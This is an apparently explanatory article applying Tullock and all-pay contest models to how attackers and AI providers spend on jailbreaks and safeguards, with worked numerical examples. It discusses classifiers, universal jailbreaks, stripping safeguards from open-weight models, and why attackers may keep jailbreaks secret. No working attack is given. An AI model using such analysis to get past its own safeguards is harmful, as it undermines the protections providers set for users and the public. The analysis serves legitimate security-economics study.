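# Contest Models of Spending on Jailbreaks and on Defenses in AI Models

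## Jailbreaking as a contest between attacker and provider

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, such as assistance with a cyberattack. Attackers put time, skill and computing power into finding jailbreaks, and the companies that run the models devote staff and computing power to stopping them. Neither side recovers these resources, whoever wins. Economists call this kind of situation a contest. Contest theory grew largely out of a 1967 paper by the economist Gordon Tullock on the cost of fighting over monopolies, and it is used to work out how much each rival will spend and how likely each is to win. Two of its standard models are the Tullock contest, in which more effort raises a rival's chance of winning but never guarantees it, and the all-pay contest, in which the rival with the higher effective effort is certain to win.

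### Safeguards and how they break

The provider is the company that runs the model and pays for its safeguards. An attacker is anyone who puts effort into breaking them, whether for harm, research, fame or a reward.

Providers use several safeguards together. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the harmful ones. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, measured its first generation of classifiers, jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% on an unguarded model. Staff and other AI systems also review past conversations for patterns of misuse. Finally, providers control who can use the model and on what terms. Real Python, a site for programmers, recommends throttling accounts that repeatedly probe a model's guardrails, and a ban goes further by removing access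 entirely.

Security engineers call stacking layers of protection like this "defense in depth." *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a briefing from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calculates that if each of five layers stops 90% of attacks and the layers fail independently, one attack in 100,000 gets through. The assumption of independence is weak, because a disguise that fools the screen on requests is probably more likely than other attacks to fool the screen on answers. ARI also notes that researchers have already aimed attacks specifically at layered defenses.

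Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unblock, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies them on this basis. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), speaking for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, described a universal jailbreak as a recipe that a user can reuse through all the exchanges a harmful project needs. Such a recipe is worth far more to a serious attacker than a single harmful answer.

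People disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated those safeguards as beaten almost at once. Anthropic classified every jailbreak reported by the end of that month as minor. In the best-known case, researchers at Amazon got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, once, to demonstrate how to exploit one, but Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. Any estimate of how often attackers succeed therefore depends on whether it counts minor jailbreaks.

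### The contest and its notation

In his survey *The theory of contests*, Corchón defines a contest by its contenders, the actions open to them, the prize, the cost of each action, and a success function that turns efforts into chances of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) compare the success function to a production function in economics, except that its output is a probability. In *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023) add that players cannot recover what they spend, which distinguishes a contest from a purchase.

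| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $V_A$, $V_D$ | Stakes: what the attacker gains from a break-in, and what the provider loses from it |
| $c_A$, $c_D$ | Unit costs: what one unit of effort, such as an hour of expert work, costs each side |
| $e_A$, $e_D$ | Efforts of attacker and provider |
| $θ$ | Effectiveness of defense: how many units of attack one unit of defense offsets |
| $r$ | Decisiveness: how strongly a lead in effort settles the outcome |
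| $p$ | Chance that the attacker breaks in |
| $k$ | The attacker's relative strength |

In a Tullock contest the success function is

$$p = \frac{e_A^r}{e_A^r + (θ e_D)^r}.$$

With $r = 0$, effort makes no difference. With $r = 1$, the chance that a jailbreak succeeds is the attacker's share of all effective effort. As $r$ grows without limit, the model approaches the all-pay contest, in which even the smallest lead in effective effort is decisive.

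The attacker's expected payoff is $pV_A - c_A e_A$, and the provider's is $-pV_D - c_D e_D$, so the provider's "prize" is avoiding a loss. The provider can still be analyzed as competing for a prize worth $V_D$, because adding the constant $V_D$ to its payoff gives $(1-p)V_D - c_D e_D$ and does not change anyone's best choice.

Rivals can be unequal in three ways, and Chowdhury and colleagues name them all: one may value the prize more, pay less for effort, or get more out of each unit of it. For the question of who is stronger, the three collapse into one number. An hour of the provider's work offsets $θ$ hours of the attacker's, so one *effective* hour of defense costs $c_D/θ$. Corchón shows that lopsidedness in the success function always translates into lopsidedness in costs in this way. Dividing each side's payoff by its stake then leaves each with a single figure, its cost per unit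 of stake. The ratio of the provider's figure to the attacker's is

$$k = \frac{V_A/c_A}{θV_D/c_D}.$$

When $k$ is below 1, the provider is the stronger side. For example, an attacker might value a break-in at 50,000 dollars and have a cost of 100 dollars an hour, while the provider has 800,000 dollars to lose and a cost of 200 dollars an hour. With $θ = 0.5$, this gives $k = 500/(0.5 × 4{,}000) = 0.25$.

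Contest theory predicts what the two will spend by finding the Nash equilibrium, a pair of efforts from which neither side can gain by changing its own effort alone. In the example, with $r = 1$, the equilibrium is 80 hours for the attacker and 640 for the provider, and the attacker breaks in one time in five. At that point, one more hour would raise the attacker's expected winnings by about 100 dollars, which is what the hour costs, and the provider's last hour likewise just pays for itself. If both sides halved their efforts, the chance of a break-in would stay at one in five and both would save money, but neither has a reason to halve first.

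Stakes, costs and effectiveness are worth separating because they affect spending differently. Corchón proves that two rivals with equal stakes and equal unit costs put in equal effort, even when the success function favors one of them. A provider with a better classifier wins more often, but the classifier alone gives it no reason to put in more effort than the attacker.

### Which side has the advantage

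When people can reach a model only through the provider's servers, the provider usually has more at stake than the attacker. For example, on June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on it and its sister model Mythos 5 after learning of the Amazon report. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. A hobbyist or researcher who finds a bypass gains a reward or a reputation, which is probably worth much less to them than nearly three weeks of a leading product's sales.

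The comparison less clearly favors the provider when the attacker is a state weapons program. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programs, and nobody knows what such a program would pay for a universal jailbreak. $V_D$ also covers only what the provider stands to lose. It includes harm to third parties only to the extent that courts, regulators, customers or the provider's own ethical concerns make the provider take that harm into account. A provider can therefore be the stronger side in the contest and still spend less than the public would want.

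Unit costs favor the attacker. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models cybersecurity as a contest in which each side has its own stakes and unit costs, and it starts from the observation that AI tools for attack have become dramatically cheaper. Providers can counter this with throttling and layered screening, which make each attempt slower and more expensive. ARI notes that layered defenses make an attack harder and more expensive but do not raise the risk of punishment.

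The attacker starts with an advantage in effectiveness because it needs only one opening, while the provider has to guard them all. But a provider that hosts its own model can monitor attempts and fix the weaknesses they expose. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Davies attributes the recent gains in robustness (from ten minutes to over seven hours of expert work between two models released six months apart) mainly to targeted investment and only weakly to the models' growing intelligence. If safety simply came with capability, defensive effort would hardly affect the outcome, and a contest model would have little to explain.

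But the investment is uneven. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, found that robustness varied widely across providers and domains even in the areas where developers have worked hardest, bioweapons and offensive cybersecurity. A provider has a separate $k$ for each area of misuse, and the $k$ for a neglected area may be many times higher.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, favor the attacker. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain that after release a provider cannot see how people use the copies, make them install a fix, or take the model back. Once one person has stripped the safeguards from a copy, that copy can circulate. Hosted models may also become less secure, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns, attackers may be able to study an open model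 for weaknesses that similar closed models share. In the notation, $e_D$ stops growing on release day and $θ$ drops, since an attacker can delete the defense instead of having to get around it. If $θ$ in the numerical example falls from 0.5 to 0.05, $k$ rises from 0.25 to 2.5, and the attacker becomes the stronger side with no change in either stake.

However, the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which keeps $c_A$ high. Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Hosting alone also does not protect a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can remove the safeguards of closed models too when the provider offers it as a service. Protection therefore depends on whether the attacker can alter the model's parameters,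 and downloading them is the most complete way to do so.

### Where the fit is loose

The biggest problem for the textbook model is that jailbreaks can be copied. One person may spend months finding a jailbreak that thousands of others may then use for free. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for this by giving a technique full marks for "discoverability" if it is already public and none if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. So $c_A e_A$ describes what the first finder spends, while everyone afterwards spends close to zero until the provider patches the hole. On a hosted model, publicity also brings the patch sooner, which gives an attacker who wants lasting use a reason to keep the jailbreak secret.

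The notation also includes only one attacker, although in practice there are many. Contest theory can handle many rivals, but in the standard version they compete for a single prize that only one of them wins. Attackers on a model mostly do not compete with each other, except for bounties (rewards that providers offer to outsiders for reporting a break), and any number of them can succeed. Adding up their efforts as if they were one attacker ignores duplicated searching, while treating them as separate contests leaves out the copying between them.

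Giving the attacker and the provider separate stakes accounts for the provider losing something other than what the attacker gains, but not for the loss and the gain coming from different events. A widely reported jailbreak can cost the provider weeks of sales even if the provider considers it trivial, while one that serves a criminal well may cost the provider nothing until somebody notices it.

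The model counts only $c_D e_D$ as the cost of defense, which leaves out false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. In practice, a provider can increase protection overnight, without extra staff, by making its classifiers stricter, but they then block more harmless requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and it was August before a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The parameter $c_D$ could include the harm from false positives, but only roughly, because that harm depends on how many legitimate users a domain has and research effort reduces it.

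The formula also treats $θ$ as fixed and assumes that both sides choose once, simultaneously. In Bono's model, attackers target existing defenses and wear them down, so $θ$ falls as $e_A$ rises, and a provider's own investment can give attackers more to work on. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the defender invests in finding and repairing weaknesses before the attacker decides how hard to search. In the paper's numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten the time a break stays open without making a break less likely. $p$ alone does not measure this benefit.

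These models are hard to test because neither side publishes its total spending. Providers release only fragments. Anthropic reported doubling the number of researchers and engineers on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch, but gave no headcount or budget. The evidence therefore has to come from attack costs, the rewards providers pay for reported breaks, staffing, and the hours skilled testers need to break the safeguards. These figures can show whether spending moves in the direction a contest model predicts when a stake or a cost changes. It is much harder to judge whether the *level* of spending is right, because that requires money values for $V_A$ and $V_D$, which are mostly guesswork.

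## The Tullock contest with unequal sides

In his 1967 paper, Tullock assumed that rivals for a monopoly would together use up resources worth as much as the monopoly. Actual spending on lobbying looked much smaller. His 1980 essay *Efficient Rent Seeking* offered a model that could explain the gap. The contest works like a raffle in which each dollar of effort buys a ticket and one ticket wins. Beyond some point, another ticket costs more than it adds in expected winnings, so the rivals can stop well before their total spending reaches the value of the prize.

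The raffle is the case $r = 1$ of the success function $p = e_A^r/(e_A^r + (θ e_D)^r)$.

### Why economists use this formula

Nobody holds a raffle to decide whether a jailbreak works, so the formula needs some other justification. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest Success Functions*, derived it from axioms, or general properties that a contest might have. Wang (2010), in *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests*, lists six of them:

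- Imperfect discrimination: the chances add up to one, and anyone who makes some effort has some chance.
- Monotonicity: more effort raises a contestant's own chance and lowers everyone else's.
- Anonymity: the chances depend only on the efforts, whoever makes them.
- Consistency: if some contestants drop out, the rest keep their chances in the same proportions.
- Independence: the chances within a group do not depend on the effort of anyone outside it.
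- Homogeneity: multiplying every effort by the same number changes nobody's chance.

The first five axioms allow only formulas in which each contestant's chance of winning is $f(e)$ divided by the sum of everyone's $f(e)$, where $f$ is an increasing function. Adding homogeneity restricts $f$ to a power, $e^r$.

The anonymity axiom fails for jailbreaks because an hour of attack and an hour of defense are different kinds of work. Jia and colleagues report that Clark and Riis dropped this axiom in 1998 and obtained the same formula with a separate weight for each contestant, which $θ$ supplies here.

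Consistency and independence compare a contest with the smaller contests inside it, so they don't restrict a contest between one attacker and one provider, which contains none. That leaves homogeneity, which requires only that the chance of a break-in depend on the ratio of the two effective efforts, and many curves other than Tullock's meet that requirement. Homogeneity also makes Tullock's formula easy to work with, and Jia and colleagues think this probably explains its popularity.

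A more concrete justification assumes that luck affects who wins. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. If the random factors follow an exponential distribution (many small values and a few large ones), the attacker's chance of winning is exactly the Tullock formula with $r = 1$. Some models of races to make a discovery first lead to the same formula. In these derivations, a higher $r$ means less noise.

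### The equilibrium when r = 1

With $r = 1$, one more unit of attack effort raises the chance of a break-in by

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial e_A} = \frac{θ e_D}{(e_A + θ e_D)^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{e_A}.$$

The attacker keeps adding effort until this gain, multiplied by the stake $V_A$, just equals the unit cost $c_A$. Multiplying both sides of that condition by $e_A$ gives the attacker's total spending. The same steps give the provider's:

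$$c_A e_A = p(1-p)V_A, \qquad c_D e_D = p(1-p)V_D.$$

Each side spends the same share of its own stake, $p(1-p)$. A 1% increase in effort by either side shifts the odds by 1%, so it changes $p$ by the same amount whichever side makes it. Each side will therefore spend on that change in proportion to its stake.

To find $p$, divide the attacker's equation by the provider's and rearrange:

$$\frac{e_A}{θ e_D} = \frac{V_A/c_A}{θ V_D/c_D} = k.$$

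The left-hand side is also $p/(1-p)$, the odds of a break-in. The attacker's relative strength $k$ is therefore simply the odds that the attacker wins, and

$$p = \frac{k}{1+k}, \qquad \text{share of stake spent} = \frac{k}{(1+k)^2}.$$

Baik (2004), in *Two-Player Asymmetric Contests with Ratio-Form Contest Success Functions*, proves the equal-share rule for rivals who differ in both their stakes and their abilities. Under this rule, the ratio of the two sides' spending in money equals the ratio of their stakes. If a provider has a hundred times as much at stake as an attacker, it spends a hundred times as much money, even if its defenses are excellent or the attacker's tools are almost free. Unit costs and the effectiveness of the defense change how much both sides spend and who wins, but not the ratio of their spending.

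The share $p(1-p)$ peaks at a quarter when the sides are evenly matched. As the gap between them grows, in either direction, both sides spend a smaller share of their stakes. Economists call this the discouragement effect. The weaker side cuts back because it is unlikely to win, and the stronger side can then spend less too.

In this model, the break-in probability $p$ also stays above zero however strong the provider is. If the attacker gave up completely, any defense at all would be enough, so the provider would cut its spending to almost nothing, and the attacker would then come back. No pair of efforts with zero attack is therefore stable.

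### A worked example

Suppose a break-in would cost the provider 100 million dollars and bring the attacker 1 million, unit costs are equal, and $θ = 1$. Then $k = 0.01$. The table shows this case and how the results change as the attacker's unit cost falls while everything else stays the same.

| Attacker's unit cost, relative to provider's | $k$ | Provider spends (dollars) | Attacker spends (dollars) | Chance of break-in |
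|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.01 | 980,000 | 9,800 | 1% |
| One tenth | 0.1 | 8.3 million | 83,000 | 9% |
| One hundredth | 1 | 25 million | 250,000 | 50% |
| One thousandth | 10 | 8.3 million | 83,000 | 91% |

When a unit of attack effort costs a tenth as much, the attacker spends over eight times as much on attack. Each dollar also buys ten times the effort, so total attack effort rises about 84-fold. The provider increases its defense only about 8.4-fold, because its own unit cost has not changed. The provider's total expected cost, which is its spending plus its expected losses from break-ins, rises from about $2 million to about $17 million.

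The second and fourth rows show identical spending, although the provider nearly always wins in one and nearly always loses in the other, so spending alone does not show which side is ahead. A provider might cut its safeguards budget because attackers have become discouraged or because it has become discouraged itself.

The first row also shows that the prediction of endless attack is fragile. The attacker's expected profit is $p^2V_A$, or 98 dollars on an outlay of 9,800. A fixed cost of more than 98 dollars, such as the time it takes to replace banned accounts, would turn that profit into a loss. The attacker would then prefer to stay out, the provider would cut its defenses, and neither side would have a settled best choice. Bono includes a fixed cost for adopting AI tools for attack, but puts it at roughly zero today. Still, even a small fixed cost can matter when the provider is a hundred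 times stronger.

### When defense provokes attack

The attacker's condition can also be solved for $e_A$ at any given level of defense, which gives the attacker's best response:

$$e_A = \sqrt{\frac{θ e_D V_A}{c_A}} - θ e_D.$$

The right-hand side first rises with defense and then falls. It peaks at $θ e_D = V_A/(4c_A)$, where the two effective efforts are equal and the attacker wins half the time. Below that level, the attacker is the favorite and responds to extra defense with more effort. Above it, the attacker responds with less, and once $θ e_D$ reaches $V_A/c_A$ the attacker's best choice is to spend nothing.

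When the attacker has 1 million dollars at stake, still with equal costs and $θ = 1$, its best reply to 10,000 dollars of defense is to spend 90,000. If the provider spends 250,000, the best reply is also 250,000, the most this attacker will ever spend. The best reply falls back to 90,000 at 810,000 dollars of defense and reaches zero at 1 million. Extra effort is worth paying for when defense is moderate and the outcome is in real doubt, but it is unnecessary against a light defense, which the attacker beats easily, and mostly wasted against a heavy one.

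Defending still lowers the chance of a break-in when it provokes the attacker to spend more, so provocation is a poor argument against it. In the same example, raising the provider's spending from $10,000 to $250,000 leads the attacker to spend more, but the chance of a break-in falls from 90% to 50%. If the provider spends $810,000, the chance is 10%.

The provider's best response has the same shape, with the roles reversed. So when the provider is the stronger side, near the equilibrium it responds to more attack spending by spending more on defense, while the attacker responds to more defense spending by spending less.

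The provider in the first row of the table spends 980,000 dollars, which is 20,000 short of the amount that would make attack pointless. It does not spend the extra 20,000 because both sides in the model choose at the same time, and a provider that expected no attack would have no reason to spend anything. A provider that could commit to its spending in advance would face a different problem.

In Bono's model, attackers can wear down defenses, and their response to stronger defenses depends on how easily those defenses erode. If defenses erode slowly, attackers stop investing once defense reaches a moderate level. If they erode at an intermediate rate, investment in attack rises and then falls, as in the Tullock contest. If they erode quickly, attackers keep investing heavily and both sides end up in an expensive standoff. The Tullock prediction that a strong provider discourages attack therefore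 depends on defenses holding up reasonably well under pressure.

### Changing a stake, a cost or the effectiveness of defense

Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, showed that a higher stake for the underdog makes both sides spend more, while a higher stake for the favorite makes the favorite spend more and the underdog spend less.

These effects differ greatly in size. In the example with $k = 0.01$, doubling the attacker's stake to 2 million dollars raises the attacker's spending almost fourfold, to about 38,000 dollars, and nearly doubles the provider's, to 1.9 million. Doubling the provider's stake to 200 million raises its own spending by only 1%, to 990,000 dollars, but halves both the attacker's spending and the chance of a break-in.

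In fact there is a ceiling on what a provider will spend against a given attacker. Substituting the definition of $k$ into the provider's spending gives

$$c_D e_D = \frac{V_A c_D}{θ c_A} \cdot \frac{1}{(1+k)^2},$$

which approaches $V_A c_D/(θ c_A)$ as the provider's stake grows without limit. In the example the ceiling is 1 million dollars, even for a provider with billions to lose. This is the amount of defense that would make attack worthless, and nobody has a reason to pay for more. So if providers are much stronger than their attackers, changes in their spending should follow the attackers' stakes and costs closely and their own stakes hardly at all. That prediction is easier to test than the level of spending, since it does not require an exact figure for $V_D$.

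Differences in ability affect effort differently from differences in stakes. Wang compares rivals with different unit costs and finds that the more able one increases its effort when the other improves, while the less able one cuts back when the favorite improves. If AI tools make attackers more productive, a provider that is still ahead should therefore put in more work. If the provider's own unit cost halves in the example, it puts in about 1% more hours but spends only half as much money, about 495,000 dollars, because the attacker cuts back. Doubling $θ$, for instance with a better classifier, also halves both sides' spending, so a strong provider benefits from better technology mostly through savings.

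Under the discouragement effect, a wider gap between the two sides always lowers the *share* of its stake that each side spends. If the gap widens through costs or effectiveness, both sides also spend less money. If it widens because the favorite has more to lose, the favorite spends slightly more money.

### More and less decisive contests

With a general $r$, a 1% increase in effort shifts the odds by $r$ percent, and the same derivation gives

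$$p = \frac{k^r}{1+k^r}, \qquad \text{share of stake spent} = \frac{r\,k^r}{(1+k^r)^2}.$$

The two sides still spend equal shares of their stakes, so the ratio of their spending still equals the ratio of their stakes. But the share is no longer capped at a quarter. Baik shows that it can never exceed the smaller of the two sides' chances of winning, so it is at most one half, which evenly matched rivals reach at $r = 2$.

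The formulas hold only if neither side would do better by spending nothing. For $k$ up to 1 the attacker is the weaker side and is the first to want to quit. Its expected payoff is $pV_A$ minus spending of $r\,p(1-p)V_A$, which is at least zero only if $r(1-p) \le 1$, or equivalently

$$r \le 1 + k^r.$$

Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, give a short proof that this condition is exact. When $r$ is above 1, the first units of effort bring increasing returns, so the candidate solution, where marginal gain equals marginal cost, may not be the best choice. They show that the marginal gain rises once and then falls. Zero effort is therefore the only alternative that could be better, and it is enough to check that the candidate's payoff is not negative. The rivals differ in effectiveness in their model, in unit cost in Wang's, and in stakes in Sahm (2022), *Optimal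 Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*. All three reach the same limit, as expected if only $k$ matters.

The limit on $r$ is stricter when the sides are unequal. Evenly matched rivals have an equilibrium in which each chooses a single level of effort for any $r$ up to 2. The limit falls to about 1.38 at $k = 0.5$, 1.08 at $k = 0.1$, and just under 1.01 at $k = 0.01$. The equilibrium in the worked example therefore requires a contest at most about 1% more decisive than a raffle ($r = 1$). Above the limit, the attacker has to randomize between attacking and staying out. The formulas for $r = 1$ are therefore least reliable when the sides are very unequal, which is when a provider would most like to use them.

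These results also depend heavily on $r$ below the limit. With $k = 0.01$, lowering $r$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the provider's spending from 980,000 dollars to 4.1 million and the chance of a break-in from 1% to 9%. Luck matters more when $r$ is lower, which gives the weak attacker a reason to try and forces the provider to respond. Making attack ten times cheaper raises the provider's spending only 2.2-fold at $r = 0.5$, compared with more than eightfold at $r = 1$.

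Wang and Sahm both find that, for very unequal rivals, total effort rises and then falls as the contest becomes more decisive. Effort counts for more, which encourages both sides, but the underdog's chances get worse, which eventually discourages both. By Wang's condition, spending peaks where the underdog wins about 18% of the time. For $k = 0.01$ this happens at $r \approx 0.34$, with the provider spending 4.9 million dollars. If $k$ is above about 0.28, spending rises with $r$ until the steady solution disappears.

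Wang offers this as one reason why sports bodies may tolerate luck. In 2000 the International Table Tennis Federation shortened games from 21 points to 11, which gave China's opponents more hope and probably more reason to train. A provider, by contrast, wants a one-sided contest. Wang's results imply that the underdog always prefers a less decisive contest, while a favorite whose costs are lower by a factor of about 2.7 or more always prefers a more decisive one. A provider with that large a cost advantage therefore gains from anything that reduces the role of chance.

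This freedom in the parameters makes the model hard to refute. Häfner and Nöldeke prove that *any* pair of positive payoffs adding up to less than the prize can arise in the equilibrium of a Tullock contest with suitable $r$ and effectiveness. They concede that this could be read as a negative result, since the theory predicts almost nothing about payoffs without specific information about the contest. They themselves read it more favorably, because observed payoffs also determine a single set of parameters. In the notation here, $r$ equals the share of its stake that either side spends, divided by $p(1-p)$. Anyone who knew the stakes, the spending and the break-in rate could calculate $r$ from each side's spending and reject the model if the two values differed.

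Estimating $r$ from changes in effort and outcomes is harder. Jia and colleagues warn about endogeneity, which here means that effort both responds to the threat and affects the result. A provider that expects skilled attackers will spend more and may still suffer more break-ins, so in raw data its defenses could appear to increase break-ins.

### When the difference in effort decides

In the Tullock formula only the ratio of efforts matters. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a rival in which the *difference* matters:

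$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(μ(θ e_D - e_A)\right)}.$$

Here $μ$ sets how steeply the chance of winning responds to a lead in effort. Skaperdas also derived this form from axioms, replacing homogeneity with the requirement that adding the same amount to both efforts leaves the chances unchanged.

Hirshleifer objected that the ratio form rules out peace, where both sides spend nothing, and surrender, where one side spends nothing, even though both happen. Under the ratio form, a side that spends nothing is certain to lose if its rival spends anything at all, so neither outcome can be an equilibrium. Under the difference form, a side that spends nothing keeps some chance of winning, and the first unit of effort brings only a modest gain. If both sides have stakes of 100 and unit costs of 1, and $μ$ is 0.04, peace is an equilibrium because neither side gains by starting to spend.

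In his example of surrender, one side has a stake of 400 and the other a stake of 100, with the same $μ$. The stronger side spends about 66, and the weaker side spends nothing but still wins 6.7% of the time. In a Tullock contest with $r = 1$ and the same stakes, the stronger side spends 64, and the weaker side spends 16 and wins 20% of the time. The stronger side spends almost the same amount in both models, so if the provider is the stronger side, distinguishing the models would require looking at the attacker's behavior rather than the provider's spending.

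Surrender occurs because an extra effective unit of effort changes the gap, and therefore the chances, by the same amount whichever side adds it. If that unit is just worth its price to the side with 100 at stake, it is worth more than its price to the side with 400, so the two sides can never both be satisfied with positive levels of effort. Hirshleifer notes that this result depends on constant unit costs. If each further hour costs more than the last, both sides may continue to exert effort. There is also no surrender when the stakes are closer together, and at least one side randomizes its effort.

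The difference form fits jailbreaking in that it lets a side win sometimes with almost no effort. Somebody who copies a published jailbreak makes almost no effort and sometimes succeeds, which the ratio form does not allow against a defended model. Defense can also succeed with almost no effort, since even the unguarded model in Anthropic's test resisted 14% of jailbreak attempts. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on an open field with full information, and the difference form suited those with refuges, poor information and fatigue. Attackers usually know little about the safeguards they face, which also favors the difference form.

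The two forms also differ when both sides' effective effort grows at the same rate. The odds stay the same in a Tullock contest, but they steadily shift toward whoever is ahead in a difference contest. Suppose better AI tools double the effective effort of both sides. In a difference contest with $μ = 0.04$, a provider that leads by 40 units to 20 wins 69% of the time before the doubling. Afterward it leads by 80 to 40 and wins 83% of the time.

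*Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2015) studies two newer versions of the difference form in which both sides do settle on positive effort. In one of them, each side's best effort does not depend on the other's, so extra defense would neither provoke nor discourage attack.

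## The all-pay contest with unequal sides

In Tullock's raffle, spending is low because every rival stops early. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, explained low spending differently. When rivals value a prize unequally, those who value it least tend not to compete at all. This result comes from the all-pay contest, in which luck plays no part. The attacker breaks in if $e_A$ exceeds $θ e_D$ and fails if $e_A$ is smaller, and both sides pay for their efforts either way.

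### Why no fixed pair of efforts is stable

In the example from the Tullock contest, the provider has 100 million dollars at stake and the attacker has 1 million, with equal unit costs and $θ = 1$, so $k = 0.01$. If the provider spends 400,000 dollars on defense, the attacker's best reply is to spend one dollar more and win for certain. The provider would then prefer to add two dollars, and the bidding climbs to 1 million, where the attacker gives up because winning would cost its whole stake. But then, as in the Tullock contest, the provider would cut its budget to almost nothing and the attacker would come back.

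Whatever two fixed efforts the sides choose, at least one side wants to change its own. Each side therefore has to use a mixed strategy, picking its effort at random with set probabilities so that the rival cannot aim just above it. A pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium if every effort a player might pick earns it the same expected payoff and no other effort would earn more. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, credit Hillman and Riley with finding the equilibrium for unequal rivals and state that it is the only one.

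### The equilibrium when the provider is stronger

The attacker never puts in more than $R = V_A/c_A$ units of effort, because beyond that even certain success would lose money. The provider therefore never needs more than $R$ units of effective defense. When $k$ is below 1, the provider can afford that much and still make a profit, while the attacker's expected profit is zero.

That zero profit determines how the provider randomizes. An attack of size $e_A$ succeeds whenever the defense happens to be smaller, so breaking even at every size requires

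$$\Pr(θ e_D < e_A)\,V_A = c_A e_A, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Pr(θ e_D < e_A) = \frac{e_A}{R}.$$

This probability rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, so the provider is equally likely to pick any level of effective defense between zero and $R$.

The attacker's probabilities have to make the provider indifferent in the same way. If the provider buys the full $R$ units, it always wins, and its payoff is $V_D - c_D R/θ = (1-k)V_D$. Every smaller defense $x$ must pay the same, which gives

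$$\Pr(e_A \le x) = 1 - k + k\,\frac{x}{R}.$$

At $x = 0$ the right-hand side is $1-k$, so the attacker stays out with that probability. With probability $k$ it attacks, choosing its effort uniformly between 0 and $R$.

When an attack does come, both sides are drawing from the same range, so it succeeds half the time. The provider's average defense is $R/2$, which costs $kV_D/2$, and the attacker spends half its stake on average in a fraction $k$ of cases. The break-in chance and each side's expected share of its stake are all the same number:

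$$p = \frac{c_A E[e_A]}{V_A} = \frac{c_D E[e_D]}{V_D} = \frac{k}{2}.$$

As in the Tullock contest, the ratio of the two sides' average spending equals the ratio of their stakes.

Each side's probabilities are those that make the other side indifferent, so the provider's average spending, $V_A c_D/(2θ c_A)$, doesn't depend on the provider's own stake. If a break-in becomes twice as damaging, the provider's average spending doesn't change and the attacker attacks half as often. This average is half the ceiling on the provider's spending in a Tullock contest with $r = 1$.

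### The worked example in both models

With $k = 0.01$, the provider picks a budget between zero and 1 million dollars and spends 500,000 dollars on average. The attacker attacks 1% of the time, spends the same average amount when it does, and breaks in 0.5% of the time overall. The provider's average budget and expected losses are 500,000 dollars each. Their total of 1 million dollars is about half the total in the Tullock contest.

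If the attacker's unit cost falls to a tenth of the provider's, $k$ rises to 0.1. The attacker's 1 million dollars now buys ten times the effort, so the provider has to randomize its spending over a range up to 10 million dollars, and the attacker acts 10% of the time.

When $k$ exceeds 1, the roles reverse. The attacker always attacks, and the provider spends nothing with probability $1 - 1/k$. Each side spends an average of $1/(2k)$ of its stake, and the break-in chance is $1 - 1/(2k)$. At $k = 10$, the provider spends nothing on defense nine times in ten. Its average spending of 5 million dollars and expected losses of 95 million add up to its full stake, so it does no better than if it never defended.

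| $k$ | Model | Chance of an attack | Average spent per attack (dollars) | Provider's average spending (dollars) | Chance of break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Tullock, $r = 1$ | 100% | 9,800 | 980,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | All-pay | 1% | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | Tullock, $r = 1$ | 100% | 83,000 | 8.3 million | 9% |
| 0.1 | All-pay | 10% | 500,000 | 5 million | 5% |
| 10 | Tullock, $r = 1$ | 100% | 83,000 | 8.3 million | 91% |
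| 10 | All-pay | 100% | 50,000 | 5 million | 95% |

The provider's strategy in this equilibrium is hard to take literally. With $k = 0.01$, the provider would have a one-in-ten chance of spending less than 100,000 dollars to protect something worth 100 million, and no company sets its security budget at random. A more reasonable reading is that attackers cannot see how strong the safeguards are at a given moment, so the defense looks random to them even if the provider chose it deliberately. The attacker's strategy is easier to accept, because the probability $k$ can describe a population in which a few people attack and most never do.

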